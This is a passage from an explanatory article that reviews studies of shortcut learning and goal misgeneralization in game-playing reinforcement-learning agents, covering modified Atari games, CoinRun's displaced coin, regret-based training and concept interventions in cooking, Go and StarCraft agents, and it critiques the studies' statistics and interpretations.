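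| Space Invaders, shields moved three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 138 → 126 |
| Asterix, "Obelix" version | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 219 → 2,063 |

Everyone played the modified version last, after about half an hour with the normal one, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Fatigue could also lower scores, and Blüml and colleagues suggest it as one reason for the lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man. A second group that played the normal version in both recorded phases would have shown how much scores change without modification.

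Practice is unlikely to explain the largest gains. In Freeway, the average doubled, and the uncertainty ranges for the two versions are far apart. The ranges overlap in nine of the 15 games. This doesn't rule out a real improvement, because the same people played both versions, but eight or nine players are too few to provide strong evidence of a small improvement.

### When a modification also changes the scoring

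To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

PC = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M is the player's score in the normal game and R is the score of random play. M′ and R′ are the corresponding scores in the modified game. A result of 0 means no change, and −1 means that a player who was better than random fell to the level of random play. For PPO in Freeway, the result is (7.0 − 31) / 31, or about −0.77.

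Subtracting the random-play score helps when a modification makes points easier to get. In the modified version of Bowling, IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90, so the formula correctly counts IMPALA's result as a drop in performance.

PC doesn't correct for changes in the size of rewards. If a modification multiplies every reward by k, a player who plays exactly as before scores M′ = kM and random play scores R′ = kR, so PC = k − 1. In the Obelix version of Asterix, random play scores about nine times as much as usual, which suggests that the objects are worth more points. If they are worth nine times as much, a player whose play hadn't changed would appear to improve by 800%. The human score rose fifteenfold, so much of that rise may come from the higher point values. PPO's score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, but the same standard of play should have earned around 80,000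 points, so its play worsened much more than the fall in score suggests.

The formula can also give odd results when a player scores near the level of random play. People averaged −2.75 in normal Boxing and −0.93 with the red boxer, while random play scored slightly above zero in both. The formula gives an improvement of about 53% for people even though they did worse than random play both times, so this figure is little evidence that they had mastered Boxing and could transfer the skill.

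### Does failing an easier game prove a shortcut?

Earlier studies had tested agents on harder versions of their games, so a lower score could simply reflect the added difficulty. Blüml and colleagues try to rule out this explanation by using changes that people can cope with. They reason that anyone who has mastered the skills of the normal game can play a simpler version at least as well. Since people manage this and the agents don't, the researchers conclude that the agents never mastered those skills and choose "the right actions for the wrong reasons".

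This shows that a change did not make the game harder for people. But a game that takes less skill can still look unlike anything an agent saw in training. People know from experience outside the game that a parked car won't hit them and that a boxer in a red shirt is still the same boxer, while an agent trained only on Freeway has never seen a road where all the cars stand still.

People also had 15 minutes to notice what had changed and try something else, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. It would be fairer to compare the agents' performance with people's performance in their first minute of the modified game. The researchers could also let the agents train briefly on the modified game and measure how quickly they recover.

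A drop in performance on Freeway can be hard to interpret. HackAtari has two versions of the game in which all the cars stop. In one of them, judging by its name, they stop at the edge of the screen.

| Agent | Normal Freeway | All cars stopped | All cars stopped at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

The first three agents crossed easily in one version and almost never in the other, so a lack of moving cars can't explain their failures. They may have learned to wait until a nearby car has passed. They would then cross when the cars stop at the edge, but wait forever when a car stops close to the chicken. Such an agent would be using the positions of the cars, as its designers intended, and its only mistake would be to treat a stopped car as one that will move on. It seems a stretch to call that a shortcut.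 This explanation doesn't fit IMPALA, which did well in the first version and badly in the second.

Colour changes raise a different problem because they can remove information that the agent needs while being trivial for people. The PPO agents receive greyscale images, so a red boxer appears to them only as a different shade of grey, which might be hard to tell from the background or the opponent. People saw the red and had no such difficulty.

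Breakout allows a more informative comparison. In this game, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of blocks. HackAtari can turn all the blocks red or turn the paddle and ball red.

| Agent | Normal Breakout | Blocks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |
| M-DQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |

These agents can evidently cope with some colour changes. Their scores collapsed only when the change affected the paddle and ball, which a good player must watch. The drop therefore shows that the agents recognize these objects partly by their shade, but it is not evidence that they were following the wrong objects.

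Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo helps test whether agents that punch monkeys could reach the joey without them. PPO and IMPALA scored 0, and none of the six types of pixel agent averaged more than 81 points, although people could score thousands. The agents had probably never learned the route. But any agent that had earned its points by punching monkeys would lose those points once they were removed, so the drop doesn't show that the agents relied on a misleading cue.

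The Seaquest result is harder to explain. C51 averaged 123,622 points in the normal game and 0 without enemies. To score that high, the agent almost certainly had to surface often for oxygen, and it probably delivered full loads of divers too. If so, it had much of the skill needed to score without enemies but stopped using it when they disappeared. It may have steered by the enemies' positions, which would be a shortcut, or the empty water may have made it behave erratically, and the score alone can't distinguish the two.

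Most of these agents relied on shortcuts by Geirhos and colleagues' broad definition, but that label adds little to the fact that the agents failed. To repair an agent, a designer needs to know which cue it used. The results of Blüml and colleagues are strong evidence that agents with high scores can have fragile skills, but they don't identify the cue in most of the games.

### Games rewritten as editable code

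*JAXtari* rewrites over 45 Atari games in JAX, a system for running numerical code on graphics cards. This lets a tester edit the rules directly rather than only changing the console's memory, for example by moving Kangaroo's ladders, redrawing its characters or penalizing the agent for punching. Some edits change the rules before the game starts, while others adjust the game's state after every step.

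The developers checked the rewritten games for differences from the originals that might affect results. They had one language model compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation, and another compare the code with those rules. People then reviewed the models' output and played both versions side by side wherever the code contained an undocumented rule. The copies are still not exact, and small differences stop agents from transferring between the two systems. A tester therefore can't take an agent trained on an original Atari game and look for its shortcuts in *JAXtari*. The agent has to be trained there from scratch, and might learn a different strategy.

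The developers trained PPO agents on 15 games, three times per game, for 10 million steps each time. The games were Asteroids, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Freeway, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Montezuma's Revenge, Ms. Pac-Man, Phoenix, Pong, Seaquest, Skiing and Tennis. They then tested each trained agent ten times on modified versions, without further training. Performance fell in most combinations of game and modification, and rose in a few. In several games, pixel agents failed after a change that replaced only the images of objects.

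*JAXtari* also reports the average size of the changes regardless of direction. A 50% improvement adds as much to this average as a 50% drop, and even random variation between test games would keep it above zero. The paper is therefore wrong to infer "consistent collapses" from an average well above zero. The signed results are better evidence that the agents usually got worse.

The developers warn that some modifications do not meaningfully test generalization because they change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. For example, one modification of Ms. Pac-Man removes the points for eating pellets and raises the reward for eating ghosts. An agent that keeps collecting pellets will score badly even if it understood the original game perfectly, because it has not been told that the rules changed. The developers therefore recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and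 rewards separately, and separating easier versions from harder ones.

Their example of a new modification changes two things at once by replacing the coconuts that Kangaroo's monkeys throw with slightly larger fireballs. If an agent starts getting hit, it may not recognize the fireballs as a threat, or it may recognize them but duck too late because it is used to smaller coconuts. Changing the image and the size in separate modifications would distinguish these explanations, and this is easy to do because the code has a separate setting for each.

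### Describing objects relative to the player

Testers can also find out whether agents depend on a cue by leaving the game alone and changing what the agents receive. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an object's absolute position on the screen. In Asterix, the player moves between horizontal lanes to collect objects such as cauldrons. With absolute coordinates, a cauldron just to the player's right produces different numbers in every lane, so the agent may have to learn the same response several times. They instead subtract the player's position p₀ from the position pᵢ of each object:

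Δpᵢ = pᵢ − p₀

If the player is at (10, 40) and the cauldron at (15, 40), the agent receives (5, 0). It receives the same input if the player is at (60, 90) and the cauldron at (65, 90). The method treats velocities the same way. Shifting the whole scene doesn't change the agent's input, so it cannot affect which action the agent chooses.

Derstroff and colleagues trained two agents, one with absolute positions and one with relative positions, on 13 Atari games, with five training runs per game. The agents were otherwise identical, and both used a transformer, a type of network that can relate the items in a list to one another. In the normal games, the agent with absolute positions had a human-normalized score of 54%, where 100% is human level, and the agent with relative positions scored 110%. On HackAtari's modified games, the agent with absolute positions lost 30% of its score, while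 the agent with relative positions lost 4%.

Because the agents differed only in their coordinates, this is good evidence that absolute positions cause much of the fragility. The comparison is cleaner than the one between SCoBots and pixel agents, which differ in several ways. But the 4% isn't directly comparable with the 20% for SCoBots, because Derstroff and colleagues measure scores from the lowest possible result instead of from random play. In Boxing, for example, where the lowest possible score is −100, the PPO agents' fall from 99 to −1 would count as a loss of only 50% by their method, but just over 100% with random play as the baseline.

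Relative positions also wouldn't prevent the shortcut in Pong. They are measured from the agent's own paddle, so the agent directly receives the vertical distance between the two paddles, which the SCoBot's tree tested in the branch that revealed the fault. The new representation removes one unwanted cue, the absolute position, but makes another, the distance between the paddles, slightly easier to use. A small average loss across 13 games could hide a large loss in Pong.

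### Counting the moves that follow a cue

A better test would start with a suspected cue and check whether the agent's moves follow it. In Pong, a tester could take 400 moments from normal games, each from a different rally, when the ball is flying towards the agent and is well above its paddle. In each one, the tester moves the opponent's paddle far below the agent's and changes nothing else. An agent that follows the ball should move up, while one that follows the opponent's paddle should move down. The tester records the agent's move without playing out the rally.

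The table shows what three invented agents might do.

| Invented agent | Moves up | Moves down | Stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | 90% | 4% | 6% |
| Follows the opponent | 7% | 88% | 5% |
| Confused by the unfamiliar scene | 36% | 31% | 33% |

The last two agents would both lose heavily in a modified game, possibly with identical scores, but their moves show that only one of them follows the opponent. Stopping after a single move also keeps the agent's first mistake from leading it into increasingly strange situations, which could make a small dependence on the opponent look large.

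The test needs a control change that looks about as unusual but leaves the suspected cue intact. The tester could take the same 400 moments and shift the opponent's paddle sideways, keeping its height. Suppose the second agent moves down in 6% of these cases, compared with 88% when the opponent is far below. The difference of 82 percentage points then measures how strongly the opponent's height affects the agent's moves. If the agent moved down just as often in the control, the unfamiliar image would better explain its moves.

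The 400 moments should also include a mirrored set, with the ball below the agent's paddle and the opponent above it. Otherwise, an agent that always moves down in unfamiliar situations would appear to follow the opponent. With 400 independent moments, the margin of error on a share of 88% is about three percentage points. Taking many moments from the same rally would make the result look more precise than it is, because consecutive moments are very similar.

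Pixel agents usually receive the last four frames together and can infer movement from them. If the tester moves the opponent in only the latest frame, it will seem to jump across the court, and the agent might react to the jump. The tester therefore has to edit all four frames so that the opponent stays in the same place or moves at a normal speed.

The cues in Breakout would also need to be tested separately. HackAtari turns the paddle and ball red together, so its results can't show which of them the agent failed to recognize. *JAXtari* can recolour the ball, the paddle and the blocks separately. If an agent failed only when the ball changed colour, the tester could check whether it still moved the paddle towards where the ball would land. Recolouring the blocks would again be the control.

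This kind of test can only check whether agents use a cue that someone already suspects. In Pong, the suspicion came from reading a tree. A tester could run the tree, the network it was distilled from and a pixel agent on the same 400 moments to see which of them share the fault.

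## CoinRun: an agent that runs to the end of the level instead of the coin

Researchers discovered the best-known case of goal misgeneralization by moving an object in a game rather than by reading a policy. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and collects a single coin at the right end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it from pixels, then moved the coin. The agents usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

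### Varied levels with the coin always in the same place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. Software generates each level from a number, so the supply of levels is almost unlimited. A level ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps. The coin is the only source of reward.

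Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and always lay next to the wall at the right end of the level.

Training on many levels teaches agents to complete levels they haven't seen. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels. Agents trained on 100 levels completed almost all of those levels but only about 63% of new ones, while agents trained on 100,000 completed over 99% of new ones. But the coin was at the end of every level, so these results don't show whether the agents learned to reach the coin or the end.

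### Moving the coin

In the test levels, Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place the agent could reach. They distinguished agents that died or got stuck from agents that reached the end without the coin. The score doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because both earn zero.

An agent can also collect a coin by accident, since many coins lie on its route. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with the same amount of training, and the standard agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline policy that moved right at random. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoids monsters and lava, not because it seeks the coin.

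Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would collect the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have had some influence on them, even though they mostly ran past it.

Luck matters in ordinary levels too. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that random button-pressing earned an average of 3.28 points out of 10, which means it reached the coin in about a third of levels. Agents trained briefly, for 8 million steps, averaged 5.72 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. Keshari left the coin at the end of the level, but the result matters for tests that move it, because an agent that always takes its most probable action may get stuck,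 and a tester could then mistake a wrong goal for a lack of skill.

### How many displaced coins are enough?

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and larger shares helped more. In an early version of the results, the 2% share cut misses to about a third.

The effect of so few levels is surprising. If an agent that ignores the coin misses 41% of displaced coins, as in the 2023 test, it loses reward in only about 0.8% of training episodes (0.02 × 0.41). That small loss evidently affected what the agent learned, although under the earlier theorem about rare distinguishing levels, training could still have produced an agent with the wrong goal.

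Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins spread evenly over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues tried a similar approach in their maze, placing the cheese at random within a region around the upper-right corner, but their agent still used location as a cue until the region was quite large. How much the object's position must vary in training therefore seems to depend on the game.

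### Running right or running to the wall

"Go to the end of the level" could mean "move right" or "go to the wall", and both goals produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better.

PPO trains a network with two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and it fell after the agent passed through. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher near the end of the level, but whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, although both were trained on the same reward.

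It is hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in over 100 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Agents trained on one object and then another often kept a preference for features of the first, so someone who knows only the latest reward may predict the wrong goal.

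### Looking inside the network

Hilton and colleagues had already inspected a CoinRun network by grouping the activity in one of its middle layers into a few features, such as one that responded to coins and another that responded to buzzsaws, which kill the agent. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Coins usually raised it, while buzzsaws and enemies lowered it. In one case, the network apparently misidentified a yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin, and the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

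To check their interpretation, they edited the network so that it could no longer use a feature. If v is the pattern of activity for buzzsaws, they multiplied the layer's activity by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves activity unchanged. The second term subtracts whatever part of the activity lies along v. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded which object caused each failure.

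| Network | Killed by buzzsaw | Killed by enemy moving left | Killed by enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

The edits mostly affected the intended skill, which is good evidence that the network used these features to avoid hazards. But the edits didn't make the network completely blind to hazards. When the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it died from them in 32.20% of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

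This inspection did not reveal that the agent fails to seek the coin. If anything, a feature that detects coins and raises the expected reward seemed to show that the agent does seek them. Later, the team that moved the coin ran the same published network on their modified levels, and that agent also ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. The modified levels came from a slightly different version of CoinRun, so the coin's position was not the only change.

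Hilton and colleagues came close to identifying the problem when they tried to explain why some features had an unexpected effect on the critic. They pointed out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Ordinary levels can't be used to tell which of these it has learned, and the critic doesn't choose the agent's moves anyway.

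Removing the coin feature to test whether the agent needs it would be more informative in levels with a displaced coin than in ordinary levels. Even an agent whose goal was the coin could finish an ordinary level without seeing it, because the agent would keep moving right until it ran into the coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent would notice on its own that the coin had been moved. They let it hand control to an expert agent whenever it was unsure which move to make. It asked for help most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than asking when unsure.

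Trinh and colleagues also trained a separate controller to decide when to request help. When the controller received the screen image, it requested help at 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. When it received only the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer, it requested help at 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% without one. They suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all.

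That conclusion seems too strong. The controller did well by querying near ledges, so it may not have needed information about the coin. The result is also consistent with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found, because a network can detect a coin in a middle layer and discard that information before choosing a move. Researchers could test this by training a simple classifier on each layer to tell whether a coin is visible.

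Agents can also be inspected without looking at their features. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trained 3,000 CoinRun agents and used their network weights to predict how well they would play unseen levels. The coin stayed in its usual place, so an agent that only runs to the right would count as a success.

### Two trees for CoinRun

A thought experiment shows what a readable policy might have revealed. Suppose that a tree can test whether an obstacle is close and how far away the coin is. The distance is horizontal, and is positive when the coin is to the agent's right. The tree could be:

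```
if obstacle close:               jump over it
elif distance to coin > 0:       move right
else:                            move left
```

This tree pursues the coin, although a realistic version would also need the coin's height to reach one on a ledge. Now add the distance to the end wall to the vocabulary. The tree could become:

```
if obstacle close:               jump over it
elif distance to end wall > 0:   move right
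else:                            move left
```

Only the larger vocabulary can express the goal of reaching the wall. Someone reading a policy written in that vocabulary would see "end wall" where "coin" should be, and could predict the failure without running the game.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the smaller vocabulary is safe. Either vocabulary also allows a shorter tree that tests no distances:

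```
if obstacle close:               jump over it
else:                            move right
```

The table compares the three trees with no obstacle nearby. The positions are invented.

| Situation | Distance to coin | Distance to wall | Coin tree | Wall tree | Short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: agent at 20, coin at 60, wall at 61 | 40 | 41 | Right | Right | Right |
| Coin moved to 35, agent has jumped past it to 40 | −5 | 21 | Left | Right | Right |
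| Same level, agent has passed through the wall to 65 | −30 | −4 | Left | Left | Right |

The last row corresponds to the test with the permeable wall, where the real agents kept running right, as the short tree does. Removing the wall from the vocabulary would therefore not have ruled out their strategy.

Distillation would probably produce the short tree. In ordinary levels, the coin is to the agent's right until the level ends, so the test "distance to coin > 0" is always true. It doesn't help predict the network's moves, so including it wouldn't improve the tree's fit.

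A reader of the short tree would have to notice that the coin is missing from it, just as the goal was missing from the two habits in Marton's DistShift case. An omission is easier to overlook than a wrong word, especially since "move right" is the correct move in every training level. A tree that leaves out the coin can't respond to a displaced coin, but, as in Pong, the network it imitates still might. Fitting the tree on levels with displaced coins would help, since some of the network's moves would then depend on whether it had learned to pursue the coin.

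### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Langosco and colleagues added levels with displaced coins to training because they already suspected that the coin's position mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a way to find such levels automatically during training.

They define the true goal R and the proxy goal R̃ as two reward functions for the same game. In CoinRun, R would reward reaching the coin and R̃ would reward reaching the end of the level. A level distinguishes the goals by a margin C if some policy optimal for R̃ earns a return under R that is more than C below the best possible. A level could do this if its coin is on a ledge that the agent can avoid, but not if the coin is at the end.

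Their method relies on regret, which is how much return a policy π loses in a level θ compared with the best possible policy:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The maximum is over all policies π′, and V measures return under the true goal. Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training uses an adversary to choose the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to minimize that regret.

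An adversary choosing deliveries for the parcel robot that always goes to the last flat would repeatedly pick the one in 200 that is for a different flat. This would raise the robot's average regret from 0.005 to 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the allowed levels. If the agent can observe the whole level, this follows because some policy plays every level optimally, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum falls at most ε short of the best return on each level, so its average over any mixture is also at most ε short, whereas ordinary training gives no such guarantee.

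The theorem assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels and that the reward is correct in them. It also describes a policy that training might not reach, so the researchers tested practical versions in three small mazes, where a mouse is the agent:

- In "Cheese in the corner", the mouse should reach the cheese, but could learn to go to the top-left corner.
- In "Cheese on a dish", it should reach the cheese, but could learn to go to the dish.
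- In "Keys and chests", it should open chests with keys, but could learn to collect more keys than it needs.

The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in "Cheese in the corner" and "Keys and chests", but only about 1% in "Cheese on a dish".

They compared this with two regret-based methods. PLR⊥ stores high-regret levels and replays them, while ACCEL also makes small random changes to them. Both methods require the best possible return in a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly or used the highest return the agent had achieved there.

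In "Cheese in the corner", every regret-based method taught the right goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three mazes at every share of them above zero. The other versions failed when distinguishing levels became too rare, partly because an adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn.

The estimate based on past returns caused a more serious problem in "Keys and chests", where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a level has three chests, but the mouse has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is 3 − 1 = 2. The adversary drops the level even though the mouse still has much to learn from it. Exact regret avoids this problem, but the researchers could calculate it only because their mazes were simple enough for a program to solve.

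In the main experiments, ACCEL could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed it to, ACCEL taught the right goal even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. The designer doesn't have to suspect that the mouse is learning to go to the corner, but must let the software move the cheese. If the software could change only the walls, the cheese would stay in the corner and the mouse could keep ignoring it.

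## Cooperative games and Go: changing an agent's concepts to test its strategy

Hilton and colleagues tested what their CoinRun network relied on by erasing parts of its internal activity. A concept bottleneck makes such tests easier, because each concept has a fixed place in the network and an experimenter can overwrite it while the agent plays. In *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen, Jaques and colleagues (2022) used this method to test whether agents in a team work together.

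We can't answer that question from the team's score. In a cooking game where two agents share the reward for every soup they deliver, an agent that stands still earns as much as the partner that does the cooking.

### Overwriting what an agent knows about its partner

Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis, describes the experiments in detail. Each agent receives its own position and direction, plus an image of the 5 × 5 cells around it. The first part of its network estimates a list of concepts, such as where the partner is, which way it faces, whether it is carrying soup, and how many tomatoes are in the pot. The second part chooses a move from these estimates alone. Training minimizes

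L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss and L_C measures how far the estimates are from the true values, which the game software supplies. The number λ sets how much accurate concepts matter. With λ up to 0.5, the agents scored as well as agents trained without the concept loss. With larger values they did worse, because the training neglected the reward.

The experimenter tests an agent by replacing one or more of its estimates at every step, for example with zero, and measuring how much reward the team loses. Unlike an agent repaired by pruning a concept, the tested agent has no chance to learn to play without it.

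The basic kitchen has tomatoes, dishes and pots on both sides, so the agents can share the work or cook separately. Grupen trained ten policies with λ = 0.1 and tested each in 100 games for each of five random seeds. In one team, one agent fetched tomatoes while the other carried dishes and soup. The team's reward collapsed when Grupen overwrote everything the agents estimated about each other. In another team, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same edit didn't lower the reward. In a kitchen with an impassable counter, where the agents had to hand each other ingredients, the edit reduced every policy's reward almost to zero.

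These results fit the kitchens' layouts well. But a drop in reward shows only that an agent needs information about its partner, and it might need that information just to avoid collisions.

### A team that depends on one signal

When Grupen overwrote the partner concepts one at a time in a team that shared the work, only the partner's direction mattered. The agents seemed to rely on this one convenient cue about their partner, much as the Pong agents relied on the opponent's paddle. Direction is a sensible cue in a kitchen, because an agent has to face a pot to use it, but it would become a shortcut if it misled the agent about a new partner with different habits. Grupen suggests that such narrow conventions help explain why agents often play badly with unfamiliar partners, but didn't test these agents with new ones.

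An unfamiliar value could also have confused the agents, so Grupen replaced the estimate with each of the four directions in turn, using the pattern of numbers that the network typically produced for the partner's most common direction. Performance dropped whether or not the partner often faced the substituted direction.

This check doesn't account for concept leakage. The estimate of direction consists of several numbers, and training might have hidden other information in them, such as what the partner is about to do. Replacing the estimate with a standard pattern would erase that information too, so performance would drop even if direction itself didn't matter. A better test is to replace the estimate with the partner's true direction. If the team still plays well, it doesn't need any information hidden in the estimate. Grupen made this kind of replacement for all concepts in a different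 game, Clean Up, and performance fell only slightly. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out leakage in the kitchen.

Agents trained without the concept of direction relied mainly on whether their partner was carrying soup. The signal a team uses therefore depends partly on which concepts the designer supplies.

### Finding the agent that does no work

To find idle agents, Grupen overwrote what each agent estimated about itself, including its position and direction. An agent that can't tell where it is should struggle to cook. The edit greatly reduced the team's reward when both agents were contributing. The reward fell by a small but noticeable amount when only one agent was productive but the two shared a workspace. Overwriting the concepts of an agent that never moved made no difference to the reward.

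A person watching the game would notice an agent that never moves, so the test is more useful for intermediate cases, but it can mislead there. A useful agent might appear idle because its partner makes up for its loss. An idle agent might appear useful because changing its concepts makes it wander and block the way to the pot. A simpler test, which requires no concepts, is to hold the agent still and measure how much less soup the team makes.

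An agent can be idle even when its reward is well designed. If two working agents would deliver more soup, working would also earn more of the shared reward, so the idle agent has failed to learn the best policy. In Clean Up, by contrast, the rewards put the agents in conflict. Agents earn reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river, so each agent does best if another does the cleaning.

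### When the labels are right but the reading is wrong

In Clean Up, some edits changed the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 together. Both agents also stood still more often and stayed closer to each other. This suggested that they were coordinating and needed accurate information about each other.

Grupen then tried to reproduce the effect of each edit as a weighted sum of the effects of a few others. This linked Agent 1's concepts of the nearest pollution and the direction of Agent 4. Agent 4 regularly left its patch to clean the river, and apples then grew in the patch. Agent 1 used the two concepts to decide when to go and eat them. When Grupen overwrote either concept, Agent 1 went the wrong way and collided with Agent 2. Agent 1 had been free-riding on Agent 4's work rather than coordinating with it.

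Two edits can have similar effects for unrelated reasons, so the link alone is weak evidence. The link is more convincing here because the same pair of concepts stood out when Grupen measured idle time or distance instead of reward, and because a recording of the game showed the collision.

The method also worked in Capture the Flag, where two red agents play two blue ones. One red agent depended on information about itself, the blue attacker and the red flag, while the other depended on information about every player and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and confirmed this with a recording.

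### Go: concepts without names

Grupen had to choose the concepts by hand and needed their true values during training. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) avoids both requirements. A network first learns to play Go on a 7 × 7 board, and its encoder turns each position into 128 numbers. K-means then sorts the positions into 64 groups by repeatedly assigning each position to the nearest group centre and moving each centre to the average of its positions. Each group becomes a concept, labelled with a number such as C16 instead of a name.

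A second policy receives only the number of the group that the current position belongs to and chooses a move. It therefore treats all positions in a group alike, except that some moves may be illegal. This policy won about 99% of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program, the same share as the network it came from.

Pravetz replaced the concept in each of 500 positions with five alternatives, one at a time, and the agent's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 interventions. Pravetz presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's moves, but that was true by design because the policy has no other information about the board. The percentage mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves.

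In a second, more informative test, Pravetz "removed" one concept at a time by playing a random legal move whenever that concept came up, for 500 games per concept.

| Concept removed | Share of positions | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

C16 matters far more than C47, although it comes up half as often. Pravetz describes 51.8% as close to random play, but a random player wins only 3.5% of games. The test also doesn't show what C16 means, so someone would have to look at the boards to find out. It might contain positions that call for a clever attack, or late positions where a careless move can fill the empty points that keep the agent's own stones alive.

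### Three bad habits, or luck?

Removing three other concepts raised the win rate, which Pravetz takes as a sign that they encode poor play. If so, the method could find bad habits even in an agent with a high score. But a win rate of 100% can't rise, so the comparison makes sense only if the original win rate was lower, such as the 99.1% that Pravetz reports elsewhere for the same kind of agent.

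An agent that wins 99.1% of its games loses an average of 4.5 in every 500. By chance, it would lose four or fewer about half the time, so removing a harmless concept would often appear to help. Pravetz tested all 64 concepts, so three small rises in win rate are no evidence of bad habits. Reliably detecting an improvement from 99.1% to 99.6% would take about 4,000 games with the concept and another 4,000 without it. A stronger opponent would also help, because the agent would have more room to improve.

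Another of Pravetz's agents, which learned by imitating GnuGo, gives better evidence of an unintended strategy. It won 98% of its games even though every position it met fell into the same group, so its policy couldn't respond to the board, except perhaps by skipping illegal moves. Pravetz concludes that consistent play can exploit GnuGo on such a small board. A high win rate against GnuGo is therefore weak evidence of skill at Go. The agent's strategy was obvious from its concepts, because the same number came up at every move, but couldn't be seen from the win rate.

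The groups themselves are unstable. Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random starting points, and the adjusted Rand index between the results was 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. This index ignores how the concepts are numbered, so the groups must have changed considerably, although Pravetz argues that only the numbering is arbitrary and that the concepts' strategic content is not. A second measure, normalized mutual information, was 0.587, which suggests that the groupings still shared some structure, but another run might not produce anything like C16.

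### StarCraft: guessing what a concept means

An agent that isn't given a list of concepts can use a cue that nobody thought to name, but someone must then work out what each of its concepts means. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, tried to do this for agents that each control one unit in a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II.

Each agent derives 16 concepts from what it has seen and done. Training encourages the concepts to keep enough information to reconstruct the agent's view and, when combined across the team, the state of the whole battle. Every concept has a presence p between 0 and 1, which blends two learned patterns:

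c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

An experimenter can switch a concept fully off by setting p to 0, or fully on by setting it to 1. Sun and colleagues did this in a battle between three allied units and five enemies, with ten games per setting. The unmodified team won every game. The table shows five of the 11 concepts they tested.

| Concept | Assigned label | Wins with p = 0 | Wins with p = 1 |
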